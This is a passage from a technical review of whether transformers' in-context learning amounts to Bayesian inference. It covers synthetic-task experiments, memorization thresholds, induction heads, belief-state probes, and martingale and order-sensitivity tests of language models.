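The agreement in linear regression depends on the normal prior. If w had always been either +1 or −1 in training, with equal probability, the same two examples would favour +1 by nearly nine million to one, and the Bayesian estimate would be 1.00. The ridge estimate would still be 1.33, a value that never occurred in training. Halving both labels would halve any estimate reached by gradient descent from zero, so the ridge estimate would drop to 0.67, while the Bayesian estimate would stay above 0.99. A defender of gradient descent could reply that the network first transforms its inputs or applies a more elaborate update rule. But with enough freedom to add such changes, the gradient descent account could fit any result, as could the Bayesian account if its defenders were allowed to add concepts after seeing the result.

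Forecast uncertainty provides another way to distinguish Bayesian prediction from simple gradient descent. In the example with the normal prior, the variance of the Bayesian forecast is 1 + x²/6, which is 1.17 at x = 1 and 2.5 at x = 3. Simple gradient descent produces only an estimate of w, so a network whose forecasts widen by the right amount for unfamiliar inputs must be doing something more, such as the second computation in Kang and colleagues' construction. Shuffling the examples would not distinguish the two methods. When the examples are independent, their order affects neither exact Bayesian prediction nor gradient descent that uses all of them at every step.

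Gradient descent also predicts particular kinds of failure, which Bayes' rule alone does not. Forecasts read out from successive layers should approach the final answer gradually, as in the table. A step size that suits short prompts can also be too large for long ones. With eight examples of the same size instead of two, each step of 0.1 on the ridge objective overshoots and increases the error by 10%, so additional layers make the forecast worse. An exact Bayesian predictor would only benefit from the extra data. Kang and colleagues found such a failure in transformers they trained on Gaussian-process data. Models without normalised attention broke down on prompts longer than those in training, but models with it, which in effect shrinks the step as the prompt grows, remained stable.

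## Experiments on small models where the correct posterior is known

The cross-entropy theorem describes the best possible predictor for a set of training tasks, but a real network may fall short of it. Nobody can check this on ordinary text, because nobody can calculate the correct posterior. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial sequences generated from a prior they choose, as with prior-data fitted networks. They can then calculate the ideal Bayesian prediction at every position and compare the network's prediction with it.

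A match with the correct posterior means little if the network could have memorized the answers. Agarwal and colleagues prevented memorization by drawing a new task for every sequence, and they call such set-ups "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one, each task is a one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols. There are 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) such mappings, so training includes almost none of them.

### Four tasks with a known posterior

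On the mappings, a transformer with 2.67 million parameters made predictions very close to the ideal. Its uncertainty about the next output differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average, while the correct value fell from 4.3 bits at the start of a sequence to one bit at the end. A network could have the right amount of uncertainty and still assign probability to the wrong outputs, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the transformer's predicted distribution and the correct one. It was 0.0008 nats for inputs that had not yet appeared in the sequence.

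This task is easier than the number 20! makes it sound. The ideal forecast treats all unused outputs as equally likely, so a network can compute it by keeping track of which outputs have been used.

Tracking hidden states takes more calculation. Each sequence opens with a description of a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five symbols. After every symbol, the ideal predictor reweights the states by how likely each was to produce that symbol, then calculates which states are likely to come next. A transformer trained on sequences of 20 symbols had an average error of 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 30 and 50 symbols, the error rose to 0.013 and 0.029 bits, which is still small compared with the 2.3 bits of uncertainty in a uniform guess among five symbols. The error grew smoothly, with no jump after position 20, so the network had probably learned an update it could keep repeating.

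By contrast, a variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length, which would be considered excellent in most experiments, but 1.79 bits at 50 symbols. Close agreement with Bayes at the training length is therefore weak evidence of agreement on much longer prompts, including many-shot ones.

The other two tasks were linear regression and recall. In regression, the transformer's forecast was 0.034 nats from the exact one. In recall, which requires looking up a symbol's partner in a list earlier in the sequence, the transformer answered every question correctly. But recall involves almost no uncertainty, so it tests memory more than inference.

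### How other kinds of network compare

Agarwal and colleagues ran three of these tasks on other architectures. Like an LSTM, Mamba reads a sequence in order and keeps a fixed-size memory, but it updates the memory by a different rule. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain feed-forward network, which here received the whole sequence at once. The errors below are in bits.

| Network | Mappings | Hidden-state tracking | Recall accuracy |
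|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | at chance |

The LSTM's failure to track hidden states contrasts with the GINC experiments, where an LSTM beat the transformers on data from hidden Markov models. A likely reason is that GINC uses the same five concepts throughout training, so a network can store their transition tables in its weights. In this experiment, each sequence has a new table, which the network has to read from the prompt and apply.

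Agarwal and colleagues conclude that attention lets a transformer carry out every operation these tasks require, while each of the other networks struggles with at least one. The table is weaker support for this than it seems. The transformer in the table has an error on hidden states about 650 times as large as the 0.000075 bits reached by a different transformer of almost the same size. The LSTM's error is only about eight times that of the transformer in the table. Tuning may therefore explain some of the differences between architectures, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods might narrow them.

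The paper also limits its main claim to tasks in which a predictor can take in evidence one item at a time, either to eliminate hypotheses or to track a state. The claim does not extend to choosing between different kinds of hypothesis.

### Choosing between kinds of rule

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) takes up that harder problem. In its basic set-up, half of the sequences come from an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the numbers 0 to 15. The other half come from a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around at 16. If 3 goes to 7 and 10 goes to 14, the mapping may be a rotation by 4 or an arbitrary mapping that happens to fit.

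A single pair doesn't help the ideal predictor tell these possibilities apart, because it always fits some rotation. A second pair is certain to fit the same rotation if the mapping is a rotation, but has a 1/15 chance of fitting it if the mapping is arbitrary. If it fits, the odds on a rotation become 15 to 1, and a third pair that fits raises them to 15 × 14, or 210 to 1. Bayes' rule favours the simpler kind of mapping here without an added preference for simplicity, because a smaller class of mappings makes more specific predictions.

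A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to do this with an average error of 0.12 bits. Its forecasts implied a probability of rotation that was within 0.04 of the correct value on average. When a later pair broke the pattern, its forecasts stopped reflecting the rotation hypothesis in a single step. A version with 25 million parameters reduced the error to 0.008 bits.

Then Dalal and colleagues relabelled the numbers at random in every sequence and put the key to the labels at the beginning. For an ideal Bayesian, this changes only the names of the outputs. The network failed, with an error of 1.28 bits, and a network with 316 million parameters did hardly better, at 1.17 bits. When the random labels stayed the same in all sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits. In separate tests, a network learned to decode the key perfectly, but one that had to decode it and also add a number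 reached only 18.6% accuracy, where guessing would give about 6%. Networks could learn the two operations separately but had difficulty combining them.

Networks could still learn rules that require only matching when the symbols were relabelled. An involution pairs up the symbols, so that if 3 goes to 7 then 7 goes to 3. Networks distinguished involutions from arbitrary mappings with an error of about 0.01 bits, whether or not the labels changed. They could also tell involutions from mappings that move symbols around in cycles of three. Neither of these two classes contains the other, so a preference for the narrower class cannot explain that result. But networks failed on rules of the form ax + b, and on polynomials up to the fifth degree, even with ordinary number labels. Dalal and colleagues tried increasing the network to 25 million parameters only for ax + b, and it did not help. They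 did not try the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning of rotations, so networks may still be able to learn these rules.

The network that failed on relabelled rotations still correctly ruled out outputs that had already been used. It behaved like a Bayesian whose prior excluded rotations, although half of its training sequences came from them. Its predictions therefore fit the matching claim but not the optimality claim. A trained network's prior depends on what the network has learned to compute as well as on its training data. If a network cannot compute a concept from the prompt, that concept has in effect a prior of zero, and adding examples will not make the network use it.

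### Training on a limited set of tasks

In these experiments every sequence used a new task, so the prior over training tasks was also the prior over all tasks. Real training data contain a finite number of tasks, and a user may want something that was not among them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on a fixed set of M linear regression problems, each defined by a vector w of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A sequence has up to 16 examples, with normal noise of variance 0.25 added to the answers.

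The memorizing and generalizing predictors serve as the two ideals for comparison. The memorizing predictor's estimate of w is an average of the M training vectors, weighted by how well each fits the examples:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

The generalizing predictor uses ridge regression because the tasks are drawn from a normal distribution. The memorizing predictor does better on the training objective, but it can only estimate a new task as a weighted average of the training tasks.

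With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, their predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and they did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks but slightly worse on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Training on more sequences from the same tasks brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it.

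The memorizing predictor converges to ridge regression as the number of tasks grows, but slowly. In eight dimensions, halving the typical gap between neighbouring tasks takes 2⁸, or 256, times as many tasks. The transformers approached ridge regression with far fewer tasks than the memorizing predictor needed.

Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because they took the Bayesian account to say that a network's prior is the distribution of its training tasks. The network does depart from that prior, and it can solve new tasks only because it does. But ridge regression is exact Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior. Their experiment therefore refutes the optimality claim for that network and data, but not the matching claim, because the network still matches Bayesian inference with a prior that the training data did not supply.

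That does not explain where the wider prior comes from. Network size and training method both affect it. Adding or widening layers raised the threshold, so larger networks memorized more. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training, lowered the threshold.

### Loss and complexity as an explanation

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains the wider prior by a preference for simple solutions. Its experiments cover three settings, each with a limited number of training tasks:

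- In "balls and urns", each task is an urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball, and the network predicts the next draw. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each type, much like the counting rule for coins. The memorizing predictor works out which of the training urns the draws are likely to come from.
- Linear regression follows the design of Raventós and colleagues.
- In classification, the prompt lists noisy items with labels and ends with another noisy copy of one of them, whose label the network must supply. The memorizing predictor knows the labels from training and ignores the prompt. The generalizing predictor copies the label of the most similar items in the prompt.

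In all three, the transformers' forecasts moved between the two predictors as the number of tasks and the amount of training changed. The paper describes a network's forecast as a weighted average of the memorizing forecast M and the generalizing forecast G:

$$\text{forecast}=s\,M+(1-s)\,G,\qquad \log\frac{s}{1-s}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\big(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G(D)^{\beta}\big)\ln 2$$

Here N is the number of training steps and D is the number of tasks. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the two predictors, which the paper estimates by compressing the code and data each would need. The memorizing predictor must store every task, so its complexity grows with D.

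This is Bayes' rule in log-odds form, applied to training instead of to the prompt. Complexity sets the prior odds between the two predictors, and the training data provide the evidence. A true Bayesian would count every training sequence in full, but networks make less and less use of each additional one, and the exponent 1 − α accounts for this.

The formula's only free parameters are α, β and γ. The paper fitted them to some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs and predicted the networks' forecasts at the remaining checkpoints, then repeated this for 72 sets of runs with different settings and networks. The average fit was very good, with an R² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns, and 0.92 agreement for classification. The three parameters can differ between settings and networks. For example, β fell as the feed-forward layers became wider, which means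 the formula's penalty for complexity is smaller for wider networks. This agrees with the finding that larger networks memorize more.

### How longer training can remove generalization

With an intermediate number of tasks, the transformers first learned to solve new ones and later lost the ability, while still improving on the tasks in their training set. The formula explains why. Early in training the complexity penalty dominates, so the generalizing predictor gets most of the weight. The memorizing predictor's small advantage in loss then accumulates step by step until it outweighs the penalty. The weights are equal when

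$$N^*=\left[\frac{\text{complexity penalty}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α is 0.5 and increasing the number of tasks doubles the penalty and halves the advantage in loss, the ratio of penalty to advantage becomes four times as large. Generalization then lasts 16 times as long. The experiments with balls and urns confirmed that this period grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last two observations departed from the predicted curve.

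On this view, networks above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found would still switch to memorizing, but only after a long delay. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that with 256 or 512 regression tasks, transformers approached both the memorizing predictor and ridge regression as training went on, but approached the memorizing one faster. The paper presents this as refuting the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression. But those networks still generalized after 100,000 steps, so their eventual switch is an extrapolation. Under the formula, the delay can also become practically infinite when the two predictors give nearly the same forecasts.

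### Induction heads and task recognition heads

The evidence so far concerns what networks predict. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined how networks compute their predictions. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

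Every network began by predicting from the overall frequency of each state in the sequence. Networks trained on few chains then memorized them. Networks trained on many chains stayed at this first stage for a while, then abruptly learned to use the frequencies of neighbouring pairs, which let them predict new chains too. Different circuits perform these two strategies.

The circuit for new chains is an induction head, a structure that researchers first identified in large language models. Suppose the model must predict the next state in the sequence A B D A C D A B D A. The first attention layer stores at each position a copy of the state before it. The second layer attends to positions where the stored copy matches the current state, A, and reads the states there. Those states are B, C and B, so the circuit gives B a probability of two-thirds and C one-third.

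In its pure form, this is close to Bayesian inference but not identical. With ten states and all transition tables equally likely beforehand, an exact Bayesian would add one to each count. That would give B a probability of 3/13, or 23%, and leave some probability for every state that had never followed A. The two forecasts agree only after A has appeared many times. The basic copying circuit alone would be overconfident on short prompts, though other parts of a full network could correct this.

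For chains it has memorized, the network uses what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. Its first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors across the sequence into a "task vector", and the last feed-forward layer combines that with the current state to look up a transition table. This resembles adding up evidence in log odds, since the log-likelihood of a chain is a sum with one term for each pair. But the average is the same for ten pairs as for a thousand in the same proportions, while the correct posterior is far more concentrated after a thousand. To match the posterior at every length, a network would have to get the number of pairs from somewhere else.

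Gibson and colleagues took the task vector that a network had formed on a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted with the first chain's transition table, as the mechanism claim requires. Linear read-outs also indicated that the vector encodes the posterior over chains rather than the pair frequencies. So at least one small transformer forms something like a posterior over its training tasks and uses it to make predictions.

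Below about 94 chains, the network began memorizing before the induction head could form. Above that number, the induction head formed first, but the network later switched to memorizing if training continued. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated how the time to this switch grows with the number of chains. They estimate that beyond roughly 7,000 chains the switch would never happen, because the network has too little capacity to store so many tables. This estimate conflicts with a reading of *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* in which enough training would always lead to memorization, unless the two predictors nearly coincide.

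### Belief states in activations

A Markov chain's transition table stays the same throughout a sequence, so the posterior over chains normally converges. In other processes a hidden state keeps changing, and the predictor has to keep revising its probability distribution over the possible hidden states. That distribution at a given moment is called a belief state.

Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a source that repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random bit, in that order. Suppose we start reading at an unknown point, so each of the three has probability 1/3 of coming next. If we read a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, because the random bit is 1 only half the time. The random bit therefore comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If we then read a 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 each have probability 1/2 of coming next.

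At this point 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, as they were before we read any digits, but the belief states differ. If the next digit is 0, the digit after it is certain to be 1, whereas a 0 at the very start would have been followed by a 1 with a probability of only 2/3.

In general, write the belief state as a row vector b, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another. The update after seeing x is

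$$b'=\frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the probability of x.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on tokens from a process with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal within a triangle. The researchers looked for a linear map from the transformer's 64 final-layer activations to the correct beliefs, and the map they found reproduced the fractal. To check that they had not simply forced the activations into the expected shape, they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, where it also worked. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the untrained architecture did not supply it.

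For the process with 36 belief states, the pattern appeared only in the combined activations of all layers. This makes sense because the final layer only has to predict the next token, so distinctions that don't affect that prediction can disappear before the final layer.

Other architectures can form similar structures. Agarwal and colleagues found that, when Mamba tracked hidden states, its final-layer activations fell into five clusters, one for each state. A linear read-out of the correct uncertainty had an R² of 0.40 for Mamba and 0.004 for the LSTM, which had failed the task. These read-outs do not show that the network uses the information, unlike the experiment with exchanged task vectors.

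### Can experiments still refute the reinterpretation?

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* concludes that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a preference for simplicity and inefficient use of training data. This general claim is hard to refute, because whenever a network departs from the best predictor for its training data, one can say it preferred something simpler. The paper's formula is much easier to test, because it has few free parameters and predicts the behavior of checkpoints that weren't used to fit it.

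For three of the classification conditions, the estimated complexities could not explain why networks memorized a small number of items so readily. The paper multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five in those conditions only, and the fit improved. In other runs, networks moved only partway towards the memorizing predictor, although the formula predicts they should reach it. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some of them closer to the prediction, but longer training or a small change to the schedule could undo the effect.

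The experiments on Markov chains raise a more basic problem. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without altering the network's architecture or data, the number of chains at which networks began to generalize roughly doubled, even though the loss and complexity of the two ideal predictors had not changed. A defender could refit the parameters, since they are allowed to depend on how a network learns, but then much of the explanation would come from learning speeds. Near the boundary, some networks soon formed an induction head, while others that differed only in their random seeds did not form one during the experiment. A formula that gives one weighting for each number of tasks and training steps cannot describe both groups.

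Prompts from new tasks would provide a sharper test. In the formula, the weights of the two predictors depend on training and don't change with the prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure between the two would update those weights as well. Suppose that training leaves them equal, and that each example from a new task is on average e^0.5 times as likely under the generalizing predictor. After 16 examples, the odds in favor of that predictor would be e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. The Bayesian would then give the memorizing predictor almost no weight, while the formula would still give it half. So far the paper has fitted the formula only to sequences from training tasks, and it names new tasks as a next step. If the weights did shift with the prompt, this version of the account would be wrong, though a more fully Bayesian version might replace it.

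### From small models to language models

These experiments show that transformers can perform accurate Bayesian inference and can learn to do so through ordinary training. They do not show whether language models do the same. Failure in such a simple setting also does not show that a network cannot do Bayesian inference in natural language, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that it does. Their LSTM failed at tracking hidden states from a new table, yet an LSTM did very well on GINC prompts. Success depends on what a task requires, and natural language may not require what the simple setting does.

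We also cannot tell from the small models whether a language model memorizes or generalizes. Text from the internet is not divided into a countable number of tasks. Its variety should favour generalization and the size of the network should favour memorization, but nobody knows which effect is stronger. The answer may well differ between kinds of behaviour.

The distinction matters for prompting because the two strategies need different numbers of examples. Picking out one of 64 known Markov chains takes at most six bits of information, while learning an unknown ten-state chain means estimating 90 separate probabilities. Recognition therefore needs a shorter sequence than generalization, as Gibson and colleagues note. If language models work similarly, a few examples should be enough to evoke a familiar task or persona, while an unfamiliar one would need many more and would emerge gradually.

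Dalal and colleagues tested five older pretrained models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on their involution task. The models' uncertainty fell as evidence accumulated, but their average errors were between 0.55 and 1.07 bits, compared with about 0.01 for the small transformer trained on the task. Part of this gap comes from rough measurement, because the researchers had to estimate some models' forecasts from only 20 samples.

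The comparison is also hard to interpret because the prompts told the models that the function was one-to-one, but not that half of all such functions in the test were involutions. In one of the paper's worked examples, three observations multiply the odds on an involution by 17. This raises a prior probability of 50% to 95%, but a prior of one in a thousand to less than 2%. A perfect Bayesian with the lower prior would look badly calibrated in this test. To judge a pretrained model fairly, a researcher has to estimate its prior too, or test a property that holds whatever the prior is.

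## Tests of whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another

The martingale property, mentioned earlier, holds whatever the prior is, as long as the order of the examples carries no information. The next item and any later one must get the same forecast from the same data:

$$P(x_{n+1}=x\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=P(x_{n+k}=x\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

A researcher can test this using only the model's own forecasts.

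### What the property demands of a series of coin tosses

Suppose a coin has landed heads, tails, heads. The counting rule from the earlier coin example gives heads a probability of 3/5, or 0.6, on the fourth toss. To forecast the fifth toss, we can simulate the fourth using that probability. With probability 0.6 the simulated toss is heads, and the forecast for heads rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it is tails, and the forecast falls to 3/6. The average forecast is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. Simulating a hundred tosses would not change the average either, because simulated tosses contain no information about the real coin.

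The predictor that assigns probability 0.9 to each toss repeating the last one violates the property. After one heads, its probability of heads is 0.9 for the next toss but 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for the one after, and it approaches 0.5 for later tosses.

The property follows from exchangeability because, if swapping the fourth toss with the tenth never changes the probability of a sequence, heads must be equally likely in both positions. A model that violates the property therefore cannot be performing Bayesian inference that treats examples as independent draws from one concept, whatever the prior.

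Passing the martingale test proves less than failing it, because a predictor can pass without being an exchangeable Bayesian. Suppose a predictor starts at 0.5 and moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards 1 after each heads and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each tails. If the tosses are drawn from its own forecasts, its average next forecast equals its current one, so it has the martingale property. But its forecast is 0.495 after heads then tails and 0.505 after tails then heads, because it gives more weight to recent tosses, which an exchangeable Bayesian would not do.

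Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to illustrate why consistent forecasts matter in practice. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest, so that it can decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's average forecast changes merely because it reads its own output, its forecast for a patient depends on whether it fills in that patient first or last. They call such a change an "introspective hallucination".

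### Uncertainty that more data can reduce

A forecast of 0.5 for heads can mean that the forecaster knows the coin is fair or knows nothing about its bias. Statisticians call uncertainty about the bias epistemic, and observing more tosses reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the next toss that remains even when the bias is known.

Simulated continuations can separate uncertainty about the coin's bias from the randomness of each toss, which a single forecast cannot do. If the counting rule is used to generate thousands more tosses after one head in two, the frequency of heads settles at a different value in each continuation. Across many continuations, these values have a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.08 after twenty heads in forty tosses. Knowing the coin's bias would remove 20% of the variance in the next toss in the first case and about 2% in the second.

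The distribution of these long-run frequencies is called the martingale posterior. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) notes that it is the same as the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the predictor is exchangeable. If the average forecast drifts as the invented record grows, the long-run frequencies no longer reflect the information the model had at the start, and we cannot use them to estimate how much another real example would help.

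Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, use such continuations to check whether a model suits a task. They compare how well the model predicts real held-out examples with how well it predicts examples it has generated. Their method assumes that the model is at least approximately exchangeable.

### The experiments of Falck, Wang and Holmes

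Falck and colleagues tested this assumption with three kinds of artificial data:

- coin tosses with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of heads
- numbers from a normal distribution with variance one and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- patient records for a made-up disease, in which half the patients have a fever, and the disease affects 70% of those with a fever and 30% of the others

The prompts stated that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3 (2.7 and 170 billion parameters), GPT-3.5 and, in some of the tests, GPT-4. For the coins and numbers, a model was given a record of 20, 50 or 100 observations and sampled 200 continuations, which were either half or twice as long as the record.

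Falck and colleagues then calculated three statistics.

1. They subtracted the average of the second half of each path from the average of the first half. Over many paths the result should be close to zero. For the normal distribution they did the same with squared values.
2. They checked whether each item was related to the next one in the same way as to later ones. The toss-repeating predictor shows why this is necessary. Before it has seen any tosses, it gives heads a probability of 0.5 at every position, so it passes the first check. But neighbouring tosses are both heads 45% of the time, and tosses two places apart only 41% of the time.
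3. They measured how widely the estimated parameter, such as the frequency of heads, varied from path to path, and how quickly this spread shrank as the record grew.

The third statistic can catch a predictor that ignores the tosses it generates. Such a predictor passes the other two checks because its forecast never moves. Llama 3.1 8B behaved much like this when Li and colleagues added 16 tosses to the end of a line of 64. Its next-toss forecast did not respond to the added tosses at all, whereas a Bayesian's would have moved by about a fifth of any change in their proportion of heads.

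Falck and colleagues compared the first two statistics with the range that an exact Bayesian would produce when sampled in the same way.

| Data | Sampled paths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | Half the length of the record | Mostly consistent, except for GPT-4 and the small GPT-3 |
| Coin tosses | Twice the length | More frequent violations |
| Coin tosses | Ten times the length (Llama 2 and Mistral only) | Severe violations, with a steady drift towards one outcome |
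| Normal, mean 0 | Half the length | Often consistent |
| Normal, mean −1 | Half the length | Clear violations in all models except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records | Half the length | Violations in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

So on short paths, the models were mostly consistent only for coins, the easiest of the three tasks. GPT-3.5 did pass on the normal distribution, but its forecasts varied less than a Bayesian's should. The prompt gave the variance as one, so a Bayesian's forecasts should have a variance slightly above one, to allow for uncertainty about the mean. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a variance of 0.71.

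GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models post-trained to follow instructions, generally did worst. The large GPT-3, which is similar to GPT-3.5 but lacks that training, did better. Falck and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models less Bayesian, but two models are weak evidence. Fine-tuning the small GPT-3 on similar data brought it closer to consistency, though it still failed some checks.

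The spread of a Bayesian's estimates should halve when the record quadruples in length. With a fair coin and short paths, the spread shrank more slowly than this for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident on small samples. The large GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. Discounting all evidence by a constant factor, as the α-posterior does, cannot explain the slow rate. If every toss counted for half, the spread in long records would be about 1.4 times as wide, but it would still halve each time the record quadrupled in length.

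### Why a different prior would not explain the violations

The comparison used a reference Bayesian with one particular prior, but it is still fair to models with other priors, because the first two statistics are zero on average for any exchangeable predictor. The prior affects only how far they scatter around zero by chance, and this effect soon becomes negligible. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, posteriors from different priors approach the same normal distribution as data accumulate. This holds under mild conditions, chiefly that the priors do not rule out values near the truth. In the test with 50 tosses, Falck and colleagues replaced a uniform prior with one whose mean probability of heads was one in twelve, and the range of acceptable results changed by about 0.0001.

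They argue more informally that extreme priors cannot explain the third statistic. Suppose Llama 2 had a prior worth 200 tosses of a fair coin. Its uncertainty would then shrink slowly, because a hundred new tosses would add little to the prior, but it would also start out very low. After 20 tosses, the standard deviation would be about 0.03, compared with 0.10 under a uniform prior, and Llama 2 did not show such a narrow spread on short records. GPT-3.5 was confident on small samples, which would require a strong prior near the true value. Such a prior would also have kept its spread narrow on large samples, but there its spread was wider than a Bayesian's.

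### Doubts about exchangeability

This argument covers every reasonable prior over coins with independent tosses, but not a Bayesian who suspects that the tosses are dependent. The prompt stated that they were independent, but such statements are sometimes false, and a person who types out "random" tosses tends to avoid long runs. A Bayesian with this suspicion may legitimately violate the martingale property. Falck and colleagues themselves consider the possibility that a model is uncertain about what kind of text it is processing and updates its estimate at every step.

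This is again the looser form of the matching claim, so anyone who relies on the reply should say in advance which concepts would make a record drift steadily towards one outcome. The reply fits the optimality claim better, because the best predictor of internet text would not treat every list of tosses as a fair sample, whatever its heading.

A related test avoids the difficulty because it applies whether or not a Bayesian treats the data as exchangeable. The probability a Bayesian gives a fixed hypothesis must, on average, stay the same when new evidence arrives. In the earlier example, five gloomy forecasts gave a probability of 0.20 that the writer was a habitual pessimist. The next forecast had a 0.42 probability of being gloomy. A gloomy forecast would raise the probability of pessimism to 0.42, and a cheerful one would lower it to 0.03. The average of these two results, weighted by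 how likely each is, is again 0.20. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the idea to models that reason in writing. If a model's changes of opinion are predictable from its starting opinion, something other than new evidence is driving them.

### Errors that build up

Another reply is that small errors accumulate when a model reads its own output. If each invented item has a probability p of going wrong, the probability of at least one error in m items is

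$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If p is 1%, this is 22% for 25 tosses and 63% for 100. Falck and colleagues therefore gave most weight to short paths and removed outlying paths before calculating the first two statistics.

Newer models still accumulate errors in this way. *CTE-Bench* (2026) had four of them predict series of responses from software, with each prediction based on the model's earlier ones. The median first error came at the second or third response, and no model predicted all of the first ten responses correctly in more than 9.8% of the series. The parallel with coin tosses is loose, because these errors were about how a real program behaves.

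Accumulating errors can explain why long paths are worse than short ones, but not the whole pattern. If errors were as likely to favour heads as tails, a fair coin's average forecast would not change, so a drift in the same direction across many paths requires errors biased in that direction. The violations on short paths for the normal distribution and the patient records are also harder to attribute to accumulation.

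### Sensitivity to the order of examples

Researchers can test exchangeability more directly by shuffling the examples in a prompt. According to *Order Matters* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that performance ranged from near chance to near the state of the art, depending on the order.

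The effect is sometimes smaller. In text classification and linear regression, *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) found that the standard deviation of a model's loss across orders was about 11% of its mean.

More recent models also differ in how the position of evidence affects them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at four positions among neutral filler. When the evidence came first, Qwen3's stated belief moved further and Claude Opus 5's moved less. Position had no detectable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

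Prompting a model to use Bayesian updating may not make it do so. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models roughly followed the correct posteriors in a simulated trial. But the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence came after strong evidence, even if the prompt asked for Bayesian updating.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that order effects are mathematically unavoidable in models whose attention prevents later tokens from affecting how earlier ones are processed. It also argues that removing these effects exactly would take time that grows factorially with the number of examples, and ten examples already have about 3.6 million possible orders.

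### Averaging over orderings

An approximate remedy takes much less computation, and the most developed defence of the Bayesian account relies on it. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order sensitivity and failed martingale tests rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and propose measuring how much these failures reduce forecast accuracy.

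Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.6, and a model gives 0.5 with the examples in one order and 0.7 in the other. Either order alone costs about 0.03 bits, measured as the KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast. The average of the two forecasts is 0.6 and costs nothing. In general, with b for the Bayesian forecast, q_g for the model's forecast under order g and q̄ for its average over orders,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)}_{\text{cost of one order}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{cost of the average}}+\;J$$

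where J is never negative. It is the extra loss from having to choose a single order.

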